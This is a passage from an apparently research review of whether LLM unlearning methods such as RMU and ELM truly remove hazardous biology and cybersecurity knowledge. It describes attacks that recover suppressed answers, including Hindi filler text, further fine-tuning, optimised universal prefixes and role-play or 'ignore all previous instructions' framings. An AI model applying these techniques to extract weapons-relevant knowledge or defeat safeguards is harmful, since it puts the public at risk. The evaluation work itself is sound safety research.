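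The questions with readable replies may simply have been easier. A question on general biology, for example, might be unlike RMU's forget set and so be unaffected by the unlearning. Doshi and Stickland's LLMU results contain a clear case of such selection. The LLMU version of Zephyr answered only about 22% of the cybersecurity questions readably, but got 64.2% of those right. The original model answered nearly all the questions and got 43.7% of those right. Unlearning is unlikely to have made the model better at cybersecurity, so the questions the LLMU version answered were probably easier than the rest. Checking this for RMU would require the original model's accuracy on exactly the questions that the RMU version answered.

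Some of the margin above chance may also come from how the questions are written. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on unseen questions about them. The model predated these invented authors, so it had presumably picked up patterns in the questions and answers.

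Neither explanation fully accounts for the score of the Llama-3 model with LLMU. When the questions were in Hindi, it answered 37.4% of all the WMDP biology questions correctly, with every unreadable reply counted as wrong. This is about ten standard errors above chance, and selection cannot have inflated it because no question was left out. Clues in the wording could explain it only if they helped this model far more than the RMU models, which stay near 30%. The translation may have restored the knowledge or only the habit of answering, but in either case much of the knowledge was still in the model. The same reasoning applies to the 37.6% that Llama-3 with RMU scored on general biology after five jurisprudence examples.

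Further training recovered answers that prompting could not. Doshi and Stickland trained their unlearned models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. Llama-3 with RMU, which had resisted every prompt on WMDP, went from 10.8% to 72.0% on biology, slightly above the original model's 71.0%. The published RMU version of Zephyr, which Jang and colleagues had found robust, rose to 65.7%, against 66.3% before unlearning. In most cases 100 training steps were enough for a full recovery. If the models had only gone back to answering with a letter, that could explain a rise to about 30%, but not to 72%. Some of the web pages may have covered biology, but such brief training on general text could hardly have taught the models enough specialist knowledge to add the other 40 points.

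Later studies have tried to separate knowledge from answer format more directly. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) tested models that read both images and text, taking the highest-scoring answer letter as the model's choice. It also placed each option in all four positions to rule out a preference for one letter. In this test, models unlearned with a method called FASD scored close to chance on the unlearned questions, although there were only 120 of them.

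Rewording may matter more when the unlearning data consist of test questions instead of articles. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found high error rates on the questions used for unlearning but much lower rates on a separate set of reworded questions about the same claims. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) changed only the order of the answer options. The models had originally learned science questions with the options in four different orders. Of the questions that an unlearned model got wrong in the original order, it answered 25% correctly in every other order tested. For a control model retrained without those questions, the figure was 6%. This comparison is stronger evidence than a comparison with chance, because easy questions and clues in the wording would have helped the retrained model too.

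## Unrelated filler text before the question

With filler text, the question stays the same word for word, and the passage in front of it contains no biology and no answer letters. Translations and poems, by contrast, change the question itself, and worked examples show the model what an answer should look like.

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang and colleagues tried this with the WMDP biology questions on unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They covered eight unlearning methods, though only Llama-3-8B had been unlearned with all eight. Besides RMU and ELM, they included RMU+LAT, which adds latent adversarial training to RMU, and GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. RepNoise makes the activations that harmful text produces resemble noise, and Representation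 Rerouting (RR) turns those activations away from their original direction. TAR is meant to keep the removed knowledge from returning if someone trains the model further, and PB&J (PullBack & proJect) is a projection method. They checked general ability with tinyMMLU, a set of 100 MMLU questions.

Their English filler is ten unconnected, whimsical sentences totalling about 170 words. The Latin filler is ten lines, or about 90 words, of lorem ipsum, the pseudo-Latin that designers use as dummy text. The Hindi filler is about 200 words of advice on using dummy text in page layouts.

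### ELM with Hindi filler

The original Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. Unlearning with ELM lowered this to about 30%, and adding Hindi filler before the question raised it to 57.3%, recovering about 75% of the lost accuracy. The recovered score is more than 25 standard errors above chance. Jang and colleagues tried about twenty kinds of prompt, but luck in choosing the best one could not explain a gain this large.

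Answer format accounted for most of the reported gains against RMU, but it cannot account for this one, because text scoring gave 57.3% and letter-probability scoring gave 57.1%. The method also needs no special access, since anyone who can type into a chatbot can paste in a page of dummy text.

ELM's baseline score on plain questions is slightly less clear. In one of the study's tables, the row for ELM on plain questions repeats, probably by mistake, every value from the row for Vietnamese translations except the text score, which is 18.3%. If that score is right, only about 60% of ELM's replies to plain questions were readable, and text scoring would overstate the gain from filler. However, a second set of results for the same model used letter-probability scoring throughout and gave 30.2% on plain questions and 55.1% with Hindi filler, a recovery share of 69%.

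The first row below shows those second results. The recovery shares for Mistral and Llama-3 are based on the original accuracies that Gandikota and colleagues published with ELM.

| Model unlearned with ELM | Original | Plain | English filler | Latin filler | Hindi filler | Recovery share, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 66.5% | 30.2% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 55.1% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6% | 28.9% | 30.6% | 30.3% | 47.2% | 47% |
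| Llama-3-8B | 71.2% | 34.5% | 40.8% | 34.3% | 59.2% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3% | 33.0% | 39.6% | 35.8% | 53.7% | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another ELM version | 71.3% | 32.5% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 57% |

Hindi filler recovered roughly half to two thirds of the lost accuracy in every ELM model. English filler added five to seven points on Zephyr and Llama-3 but less than two on Mistral. Latin filler gave a clear gain only on Zephyr. The study's two sets of Zephyr results differ by almost five points for English filler, so the small gains deserve some caution, but the Hindi gains are far too large for such differences to matter.

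The tables do not give the original models' accuracy with filler, so these shares rest on their accuracy on plain questions.

### The other seven methods

Jang and colleagues compared all eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Plain | English filler | Latin filler | Hindi filler | tinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 26.6% | 28.4% | 27.6% | 53.3% |
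| RMU+LAT | 30.0% | 28.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% | 50.1% |
| TAR | 27.1% | 29.5% | 28.9% | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| GradDiff | 27.4% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 45.6% |
| RepNoise | 25.3% | 24.6% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 37.2% |
| PB&J | 32.3% | 32.4% | 32.5% | 32.2% | 61.2% |
| RR | 32.4% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 32.3% | 58.5% |

ELM's rise of 22 points was by far the largest. RMU's score stayed within about a point of its starting value with all three fillers, but on Zephyr, Latin filler raised it by about three points in both sets of results. TAR's score rose by two to four points, and a separately published TAR model also gained two or three points with each filler. These gains may be real, but they are less than a tenth of the drop in score that TAR had caused.

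Some of these models may resist filler only because they have become worse at answering questions in general. Jang and colleagues say this of TAR, GradDiff, RepNoise and RMU+LAT, whose tinyMMLU scores are clearly below those of the original model. They count RMU among the methods that preserve general ability, which is fair for the Zephyr version. But the Llama-3 version in the table scored only about three points above RMU+LAT, a small difference on 100 questions. PB&J and RR are better examples of models that kept their general ability and did not respond to filler.

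### Language or length

The three passages differ in language, length and content, so it is hard to tell which matters. Word count probably isn't the main factor. The English passage has almost twice as many words as the Latin one but did slightly worse on Zephyr. The Hindi passage is only about a fifth longer than the English one, yet its gains were between three and eleven times as large.

The number of tokens is harder to rule out. Zephyr and Mistral share a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, few of them for Hindi, so they split Hindi words into many small pieces. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 and can represent the same passage with fewer tokens. Hindi filler worked about equally well on Zephyr and Llama-3-8B and least well on Mistral, whereas it should have worked best on Zephyr and Mistral if the token count decided the outcome. But these models also differ in how well the original ELM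 training worked, so the comparison is only suggestive.

When Jang and colleagues translated the questions themselves into Hindi, the score for ELM on Zephyr stayed at about 29%. Zephyr may be poor at reading technical Hindi, in which case it would have scored low even without unlearning. This is less of a concern with Hindi filler, because the question is still in English.

A cleaner experiment would use a single passage, translated into several languages and cut to the same number of tokens in each. Running it on the original model too would show whether filler affects models that haven't undergone unlearning.

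### An answer that probes can read only after filler

Jang and colleagues also trained linear probes to pick out the correct answer at each layer from the residual stream, the running internal state that each layer reads and adds to. Hindi filler made the answer readable in the ELM version of Zephyr, but the probes did not yield anything useful in the RMU version.

When filler text makes the ELM model answer correctly again, a probe can also find the right answer in it, as expected. On plain questions, Gandikota and colleagues had found probe accuracy close to chance in all layers of the same model, and had taken this as evidence of effective erasure. The filler result shows that this conclusion was too strong. A probe can detect only what the model computes in response to a particular prompt, so a fact can remain in the weights undetected if the prompt does not lead the model to retrieve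 it.

These results also suggest that ELM interferes with the retrieval of the answer early on, and that filler weakens this interference. ELM's added matrices are in layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr's 32. Jang and colleagues write that ELM seems to suppress knowledge at the output level, but if the model blocked the answer only at the end, probes on the middle layers should have been able to read it even on plain questions.

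The lack of a readable answer in RMU fits with the activation sizes Gandikota and colleagues measured. On forget-set text, both ELM and RMU produced abnormal activations in the early layers. ELM's returned to normal in the middle layers, while RMU's stayed abnormal throughout. Probes on an RMU model therefore have to read badly disrupted activations, and their failure could be due to this disruption as much as to missing knowledge.

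### Why filler might weaken ELM

Jang and colleagues suggest tokenisation as a subject for future work. Unusual sequences of tokens may disrupt the suppression patterns that ELM has learned, much as adversarial strings exploit other weaknesses. This would fit the finding that Hindi filler works much better than English filler. However, the model splits the question into the same tokens with or without filler in front of it. Filler, in Hindi or any other language, can therefore affect the answer only by changing the positions of those tokens or the earlier text that the model can draw on as it processes them.

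ELM's training targets come from the original model, which is given "expert" and "novice" headings with the passage. In the published loss function, the model being trained is given the passage without these headings, so it is unlikely to learn to connect the suppression with them. If the suppression did depend on such cues at the start of a text, a long stretch of unrelated text might weaken it.

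A variant of this idea fits the method better. The forbidden passages in ELM's training are at most 700 characters long, and the model is also trained to match the original model's predictions on harmless text from the retain set. A prompt that begins with a page of harmless text may resemble the retain set more closely, which would weaken the suppression on the question at the end. Length alone would not be enough, since the English filler is over 1,000 characters long and had much less effect than the Hindi filler.

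No study has tested these explanations directly. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* comes closest, using the published ELM weights for Zephyr and Llama-3-8B. It places solved multiple-choice questions in English before each WMDP biology question:

| Solved questions placed first | ELM on Zephyr-7B | ELM on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| School and college biology from MMLU | 55.8% | 39.1% |
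| Safe expert questions close to the forbidden subject | 47.1% | 34.3% |
| Other WMDP biology questions | 39.7% | 29.6% |

On Zephyr, ordinary English biology questions raised the score about as high as Hindi filler did, so the filler need not be in a foreign script. The gain was smaller when the added questions were closer to the forbidden subject, as one would expect if harmless context weakens the suppression and forbidden context triggers it. Adding more questions also tended to raise the score, up to a point.

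Llama-3 shows the same order but much smaller gains, even though Hindi filler raised an ELM version of this model by about 25 points. Resemblance to harmless text therefore cannot fully explain the gains, unless Llama-3 processes Hindi dummy text as far more harmless than school biology. Unlike filler, solved questions also demonstrate how to answer. They changed the original models' biology scores by at most about two and a half points, which suggests that the large gain on Zephyr is specific to the unlearned model.

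Research on other unlearning methods supports the broader idea that suppression works best on text like the training data. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) calls this "Form-Dependent Bias". *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests Hindi questions written in either their native script or Latin letters. RMU and SimNPO made the correct answers much less probable when the training and test questions used the same script. The difference was 8.26 units of log-probability for RMU and 6.05 for SimNPO (one unit is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). The experiment changed the script of the question itself, which filler does not do, so the results may be more relevant to translated questions than to ELM's response to filler.

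Harmless text before the question can also bring back answers in models unlearned with methods other than ELM. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) placed three random solved questions from the retain set before questions about supposedly forgotten facts, and unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3 often gave the answers again. The team then counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 paraphrases, both with and without the added questions. On this stricter test, the share of facts that unlearned models still answered correctly rose by up to 43 percentage points. The original Llama model's score also rose, by 31 points, so much of the increase probably comes from giving the model more attempts.

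### Whether RMU has removed the knowledge

ELM's history is a good reason to be careful about Jang and colleagues' conclusion that RMU removes knowledge robustly. ELM had done well on several demanding tests before anyone tried filler text on it. Gandikota and colleagues searched for more than 5,000 steps without finding an adversarial suffix that made an ELM model write about the erased subject, while the same search succeeded on the original models within 200 steps. They also trained an ELM model further on the forget set, which raised its biology score only from 29.7% to 42.2%, less than Hindi dummy text recovered. The suffix search tested free text, which is harder to recover than a multiple-choice letter, but the score after training is multiple-choice, like those in the filler experiment.

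Filler is also unlikely to help against RMU, because the technical words that trigger its disturbance of the activations are still in the question. *BLUR* (2025) shows that a single term can trigger this disturbance. It replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with a common term from the forget set. The accuracy of an RMU model fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while that of models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO changed by less than a point. The RMU model had been able to answer many of these questions before the change, so the added term kept it from using knowledge that its weights still held.

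RMU can stop a model from using information in the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) tests unlearned models on questions about forgotten facts, with relevant context supplied. When the context was long passages with distracting details, an RMU version of Gemma-2B scored 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a variant trained to keep using context scored 0.605. If a model fails to answer even when the prompt contains the information, its failure to answer without that information is poor evidence about what its weights contain.

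An unlearned model may also stop choosing between answers. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, the RMU and SimNPO versions of Llama-3 repeatedly scored exactly 24.67% (314 of the 1,273 WMDP questions) when solved questions came before the test question. A model that picked the same letter every time would get the same score each time. If this happened, the test could not have detected any knowledge the models still had.

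Doshi and Stickland recovered answers from the RMU version of Zephyr by training it further on general web pages, which is more direct evidence that much of the knowledge survived. Optimised prefixes have also recovered answers from RMU models.

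## From a failed suffix to a universal prefix against RMU

When Li and colleagues introduced RMU, they tested it against GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated search for attack strings. The search failed, and a second team traced the failure to the noise that RMU puts into a model's activations. A third team redesigned the search to account for that noise, and the new version restored most of the accuracy that RMU had removed on the biology questions.

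### A search that failed on two prompts

GCG adds an arbitrary string to the end of a prompt and changes it step by step to make the model more likely to produce the opening words of a compliant reply. A model that starts to comply will usually continue. At each step, GCG computes a gradient to estimate how replacing each token of the string would change the probability of those opening words. It then tries some of the most promising replacements and keeps the best. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights.

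Li and colleagues ran this search on Yi-34B, a chat model about five times the size of Zephyr-7B. RMU had worked well on it, lowering its WMDP biology score from 75.3% to 30.7% and its MMLU score by only two points. They took one biology question and one cybersecurity question and reworded them slightly so the original model refused to answer. They also removed the four options, so the model had to write its own answer.

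GCG overcame the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. The RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a powerful GPU. Li and colleagues described the experiment as qualitative and the result as a signal of resilience.

The test used only two prompts, and the search faced a different obstacle in each model. The original model could already write fluently about both subjects, so the search only had to get past a refusal. In the RMU version, it first had to stop the noise, even if all the knowledge was still there. The test therefore showed that the noise was hard for GCG to remove, which is a much weaker result than showing that the knowledge was gone.

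### Why the search had nothing to follow

Dang and colleagues attribute the failure to RMU's effect on the gradient. If RMU moved the activations on forbidden text exactly to its fixed random vector, the later layers would receive the same input whichever tokens the string contained. No replacement would then change the probability of the target words, and the gradient would be zero everywhere. In a real model the activations only come close to the random vector, but the closer they come, the smaller the gradient gets and the less useful it is for choosing a replacement.

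This argument is theoretical, because Dang and colleagues did not measure the gradients that GCG receives. They cite Li and colleagues' failed search as implicit confirmation. In Zephyr-7B, they did measure how closely the activations on forget-set text aligned with the random direction. The alignment improved as they made the target vector larger and was almost perfect at the largest values, which supports the premise, at least for strongly unlearned models.

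Even if the explanation is right, it shows only why the search fails, not that the knowledge is gone. A gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in the current prompt. When it is close to zero, it cannot guide the search, but a string that restores the answers may still exist. Dang and colleagues write that RMU both erases knowledge and keeps it from resurfacing, but their argument about gradients would apply equally to a model that had lost no knowledge and only had noise added at an early layer.

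ELM, too, had withstood a long suffix search before Hindi filler brought back many of its multiple-choice answers.

### Where the noise begins

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) first studied how the noise arises, then designed an attack. They used the published RMU version of Zephyr, which Jang and colleagues later tested with filler text. For one biology question, they compared the activations of every pair of tokens at the last layer that RMU had edited.

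The tokens at the start of the question had activations clearly different from one another, as they did in the original model. From the first token of a technical term onward, the activations of nearly all tokens pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means exactly the same direction). This did not happen in the original model. With RMU, one suspicious term therefore turns the noise on, and it stays on for the rest of the text.

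Harmless questions can also trigger the noise. When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", and within a few lines was writing disconnected phrases and stray numbers. They suspect a feedback loop in which a mildly suspicious question leads the model to write more suspicious words, which add more noise.

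The switch suggests a simpler reason why a suffix would fail. In a language model of this kind, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix therefore cannot affect how the model processes a technical term earlier in the question, and the noise is already present when the model reaches the suffix. Dang and colleagues' argument assumes that RMU shifts the activations of every token. This is roughly true of the tokens after the first suspicious term, including the whole suffix, but not of earlier tokens.

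GCG's target was also a poor one for this model. Łucki and colleagues gave the RMU model a question together with the beginning of a correct answer, varying the length of that beginning, but the model could not recover from the noise and continued with nonsense. Even a search that produced the target words would therefore probably have gained little.

They also tried paraphrases, translations into less common languages and extra examples in the prompt. None of these made the model much more responsive. Similar prompts also had weak results on the same model in tests by Doshi and Stickland and by Jang and colleagues.

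### A string judged by the model's internal states

Łucki and colleagues changed both the string's position and how the search scores it. They put the string before the question, where it can affect how the model processes every later word. They aimed to keep the model from detecting the forbidden subject, so that the noise would never start.

They judged each candidate string by giving the same text to the unlearned model and the original model and comparing the two models' internal states. A closer match meant a better string. They adapted this from an existing attack on refusal training, which compares the model under attack with a copy trained to comply, and used the original Zephyr in place of that copy. They call the result "enhanced GCG".

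This measure suits RMU well. If the noise is the main difference between the two models, a string that makes their internal states match should also bring back the answers. The measure can also detect partial progress. A string that removes some of the noise may still leave the model writing gibberish, so a search based only on the opening words of the reply could easily miss the improvement.

The search succeeded, so some usable signal must have remained despite the near-zero gradients that Dang and colleagues predict. Łucki and colleagues changed the position and the measure together, so it is unclear which contributed more. Filler text also comes before the question but did very little against RMU, so position alone is evidently not enough and the choice of string matters too.

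They ran the search on only six WMDP questions, which the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not. They then placed the resulting string before every question in the benchmark. They call such prefixes "universal" because one string works for many questions, which does not imply that it will work on other models.

### Results on biology and cybersecurity

Łucki and colleagues attacked three versions of Zephyr. The first was the published RMU model. They trained the second with NPO and added a term to preserve other knowledge because plain NPO had ruined the model in early trials.

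The third, included for comparison, was a model they trained to refuse using DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a standard form of the preference training on which NPO is based. For questions on forbidden subjects, the preferred answer was a refusal, such as an apology for being unable to help, and the rejected answer was the correct option.

Each cell below gives the accuracy without the prefix, the accuracy with it, and then the recovery share calculated from the published accuracies. In the chat format, the prompt includes the special markers that a chatbot uses to identify the speaker.

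| Test | Original model | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, plain format | 64.4% | 29.9% → 53.9% (70%) | 29.5% → 46.0% (47%) | 27.9% → 49.0% (58%) |
| Biology, chat format | 63.5% | 31.7% → 51.4% (62%) | 32.5% → 49.4% (55%) | 30.0% → 47.8% (53%) |
| Cybersecurity, plain format | 42.6% | 27.7% → 35.3% (51%) | 32.7% → 37.0% (43%) | 33.5% → 36.7% (35%) |
| Cybersecurity, chat format | 41.8% | 28.9% → 33.0% (32%) | 31.1% → 36.0% (46%) | 34.6% → 36.7% (29%) |

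On biology in the plain format, the prefix recovered 24 of the 34.5 points that the RMU model had lost, or about 305 more correct answers out of 1,273. The best filler text in Jang and colleagues' tests had added about three points to the same model's score. For this model, the prefix result contradicts their conclusion that RMU robustly removes knowledge. They based that conclusion on prompts that were not designed to get past RMU's noise.

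The usual reasons for doubting a recovered score explain little of this gain. Łucki and colleagues scored answers by letter probability, which rules out answer format as the explanation. The six questions used in the search make up less than 0.5% of the biology test. The team collected at least 24 prefixes for the RMU model, but if all had been equally good, choosing the best would have added less than three points by luck.

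The string is also unlikely to have contained the answers. The search had access to the original model's replies to the six questions, so the string might carry hints about those, but a single string cannot hold the answers to more than 1,200 other questions that played no part in the search. Chen and colleagues' objection to optimised embeddings therefore applies less to this test, because such embeddings can hold far more hidden information than a string of real tokens.

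Łucki and colleagues do not report the original model's score with the prefix, so the recovery shares are calculated from its score without one. If the prefix helped every model equally, it would raise the original's biology score from 64% to about 88%, which is not plausible for an unintelligible string.

The cybersecurity results are weaker. RMU's gain of 7.6 points is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but it closes only about half of the gap. Łucki and colleagues call these results more volatile because unlearning had lowered the cybersecurity scores by much less. For the refusal-trained model, a one-point change in score moves the recovery share by at least 11 percentage points. That model's gains of two and three points are close to what noise could produce.

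Some prefixes also worked well in one prompt format and poorly in the other. In the most extreme case, one prefix gave 51.4% with the chat markers and 31.2% without them. The higher figure matches RMU's biology score in the chat format, so the two biology rows for RMU probably come from different prefixes. A prefix can therefore work for hundreds of questions and still fail after a small change to the text around them. A recovered model can also write poor text when it picks the right multiple-choice answers, and later searches of this kind against RMU have given quite different figures.

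### How far unlearning resembles refusal training

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are not fundamentally different from safety training, because both mainly hide knowledge and the same kinds of attack undo both. On the plain biology test, RMU did worse than the refusal-trained model, with a recovery share of 70% against 58%.

That ranking is not reliable. The DPO model's MMLU score had fallen from 58.1% to 49.7% and the NPO model's to 52.1%, while the RMU model still scored 57.1%. The DPO and NPO models therefore probably lost some of their biology accuracy to general damage, which no prefix could be expected to repair. A rough correction is to subtract each model's MMLU loss from the original biology score and use the result as the ceiling for recovery. The recovery shares are then about 72% for RMU, 57% for NPO and 75% for DPO, and the gap between RMU and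 refusal training disappears.

The three attacks were also not equally well fitted to their targets. Łucki and colleagues made extra changes to the search for RMU because they had studied RMU's noise in detail. They take NPO's overall resistance as a sign of deeper unlearning. NPO's lower recovery share may mean that it removes more knowledge, but it may also mean that nobody had yet designed an attack around its weakness.

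The DPO model also differs from models given ordinary safety training, which learn to decline many kinds of harmful request. It learned to decline only on the subjects being unlearned, and its training questions were multiple-choice with the correct option as the rejected answer. Training therefore directly lowered the probability of the correct letter, which may explain why the model scored only 27.9% even when the scoring ignored refusals and considered only the answer letters. NPO's loss is the rejected half of DPO's, and the team built both models from the same generated questions, so some of the similarity between the two comes from how they were built. RMU trains on activations instead, so its similar response to the attack is better evidence for Łucki and colleagues' claim.

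The methods did behave differently in one test, which used the logit lens. This technique converts a model's internal state at each layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last. Without any prefix, the best layer of the DPO model gave the right letter for 48.2% of the biology questions, compared with 38.6% for NPO and 31.8% for RMU. So the DPO model, which was trained to refuse, often still computed the answer in an earlier layer and suppressed it later, while the RMU model mostly did not compute it.

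This difference affects how someone might detect the knowledge, but it does not mean that RMU removed it. With the right prefix, the same weights ranked the correct letter first on more than half of the questions. The low logit-lens score and the near-chance probe results that Li and colleagues reported reflect what the model computes while the noise is present. Łucki and colleagues also recovered nearly all of the RMU model's lost accuracy by editing its activations, and did the same for all three models by training them further on retain-set material. The prefixes' failure to recover the rest is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

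Unlearning therefore resembles refusal training in the respect that matters most for safety, because after either one the model keeps much of the knowledge and a suitable string can make it available again. The mechanisms differ, since refusal training mostly changes what the model does with an answer, whereas RMU disrupts how the model arrives at one.

### Who could use such a prefix

Li and colleagues designed RMU for a different situation from the one in this attack. They assumed that a company hosts the model and that attackers see only its output text and the scores it gives to possible tokens. The company would apply unlearning before offering the model to the public, including after any fine-tuning by customers, and could give approved researchers access to the original model. They acknowledged that RMU does not stop people who have the weights from restoring the knowledge by further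 training.

Łucki and colleagues assumed much more access. Their search needs the unlearned model's weights and internal states. It also needs the original model, or an equivalent made by training the unlearned model until the protection is gone. Of the five recovery methods they compare, only this one requires such a model. They acknowledge that RMU's designers had not assumed this kind of access, and justify it as a way to learn what remains in the weights.

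As a practical attack, the prefix adds almost nothing, because anyone able to run the search would already have a model that answers the question. This could be the original model or, for someone who has only the unlearned weights, an equivalent they train themselves.

A hosted model would be at risk if a prefix found on one model also worked on another, because using a finished prefix requires no special access. Łucki and colleagues do not report testing this with their prefixes. The large effect of the chat markers suggests that many strings would not work on a different model. An attacker could also search by trial and error, using only the token scores that Li and colleagues' threat model allows. This would probably be much harder without the internal states as a guide, but the failure of ordinary GCG does not prove that it is impossible.

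The argument about access supports the view that RMU is an obstacle for users of a hosted system, but not the broader claim by Li and colleagues that an unlearned model has nothing to reveal even after a jailbreak. That claim is about the weights, so its truth doesn't depend on who can inspect them. The prefix changed only the input, yet the RMU model then answered hundreds more questions correctly.

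Łucki and colleagues set a strict standard to match that promise. They count unlearning for safety as unsuccessful if any method recovers substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data largely unrelated to the removed knowledge. RMU fails by this standard. A company that wants only to slow down its users could reasonably accept a weaker one, but it would need to know how long people who can only send prompts would take to recover the knowledge from a hosted RMU model. Neither the failed suffix search nor the successful prefix search measured that, since both relied on access to the weights.

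## Role-play, hypothetical and story versions of the same question

Finding a prefix by computer search requires a model's weights, but anyone can tell a chatbot to play a character or write a story. This reframing changes who seems to be speaking, what the answer is for, or what sort of text the model should write, but not the fact being asked for.

One example is the question of who Harry Potter's godfather is. A role-play version tells the model that it is a librarian who has read the series many times and that a child is asking. A hypothetical version asks what the right answer would be if the question came up in a pub quiz. A story version asks for a scene in which two friends argue over the godfather's name until one proves to be right. The answer to all three is Sirius Black, and none of them reveals it.

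A wrong answer in the story version is weaker evidence that the model has forgotten the name. Fiction allows invention, so a model that can still produce the name might have the friends settle on a different one. Multiple-choice scoring avoids this, but then the model no longer has to write the story.

### Why a framing may defeat a refusal but not unlearning

People first used these framings to get round refusals. A model trained to refuse some requests has to distinguish them from acceptable ones, and a framing changes what that distinction depends on. The model may treat the same question as harmless if it comes from a teacher or if the answer is meant for a novel. An order to ignore all earlier instructions brings the model's training to obey into conflict with its training to refuse. Once the model complies, its knowledge is as available as before.

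RMU involves no such decision. It trains on passages about the forbidden subject, not on requests, so the model never learns to respond differently depending on who is asking. Role-play framing, like filler text, leaves the technical terms that trigger RMU's noise in the question. Some framings even add to the problem, because a prompt that casts the model as, say, a cybersecurity professor mentions the forbidden subject before the question starts.

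This argument does not cover every method. A page of unrelated text weakened ELM's suppression, so a long story might do the same whatever it was about. Methods trained on questions may also tie the suppression to how a question is worded. Persona prompts slightly raised the Who's Harry Potter model's score.

### Four rewrites of the cybersecurity questions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, rewrote every WMDP cybersecurity question in four ways and tested unlearned versions of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google chat model, on the rewritten questions. The version they call obfuscation presents the question as a hypothetical about what someone might do. The role-play version tells the model to act as a cybersecurity professor helping a student cheat on a test. The instruction override version tells it to ignore all previous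 instructions and policies. The narrative version asks for a short story in which an analyst has to answer the question.

Judging by their examples, they pasted each question into a fixed template. That would turn the godfather question into "Hypothetically, if someone wanted to who is Harry Potter's godfather, how might they proceed?" The template keeps every technical term but can break the grammar, which might make a question harder to understand.

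Wang and colleagues compared three ways of unlearning. The first, steering, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which people can label. They took a feature for terms about cyber threats and subtracted a large multiple of its direction from the activations while the model was running, which left the weights unchanged. The second method was RMU.

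The third, SSPU, is their own variant of RMU. It builds RMU's random vector using only features that are weakly related to the forbidden subject. It also penalises weight changes outside the directions most closely related to that subject.

| Model | Plain questions | Four rewrites | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.6% | Not reported | 56.8% |
| Steering | 29.9% | 33% to 42% | 35.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | At most about 28% on average | 56.0% |
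| SSPU | 23.9% | 25% or less | 55.6% |

RMU's score on the rewrites is an estimate. Wang and colleagues report that SSPU scored 13.59 points below steering on the rewrites and 2.83 points below RMU. Their conclusion describes the 13.59 points as the largest difference ("up to"), but the difference was at least 17 points on one rewrite, where steering reached 42% and SSPU scored 25% or less. Both reported figures are probably averages over the four rewrites. If so, RMU averaged no more than 27.8%, close to its score on the plain questions.

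The steered model clearly did better on the rewrites than on the plain questions. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that steering is vulnerable, since the knowledge is still in the weights. But they tested only the three unlearned models on the rewrites, not the original model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from recovered knowledge.

Steering had lowered the model's score by 7.7 points. The most successful framing raised it from 29.9% to 42%, a recovery share of about 158%, so something besides recovery must have helped. The rewritten questions may be easier for this model in general, or the added text may have helped it answer in the expected form. RMU's and SSPU's flat scores do not rule out the first explanation, because an easier question helps only a model that can still use its knowledge.

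Steering is also a poor example of unlearning because it damaged the model's general abilities. It removed about 61% of the original model's margin over guessing on the plain cybersecurity questions, but about 66% on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. The steered model also scored zero on tests of truthfulness and school mathematics. Some of its gain on the rewrites may therefore come from partly undoing that damage.

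As expected from the argument about subject matter, neither SSPU nor RMU seems to have lost much of its effect when the speaker or the purpose changed. The framings affected both methods about equally, although Wang and colleagues present SSPU as the more robust of the two. SSPU scored 3.2 points below RMU on the plain questions and 2.8 points below it on the rewrites. About a point of the gap on the plain questions also comes from SSPU scoring below the 25% expected from guessing, which cannot be a sign of extra forgetting.

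Nobody has reported a search for an optimised prefix against SSPU, so its low scores may be no more lasting than those of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. Wang and colleagues developed SSPU themselves and tested it on one small model with a single random seed.

### Questions about famous people

A benchmark published a year earlier does include the original models. In *RWKU* (2024), Jin, Cao and colleagues chose 200 famous people as subjects to unlearn and had GPT-4 write questions about them. Besides 2,879 plain questions, the benchmark has 6,984 adversarial ones of nine kinds:

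- a request or command before the question
- an opening such as "Sure, here is the answer:" after it
- role-play
- multiple choice
- a reverse question, whose answer is the person's name
- synonyms or aliases
- background information about the person
- a solved example
- another language

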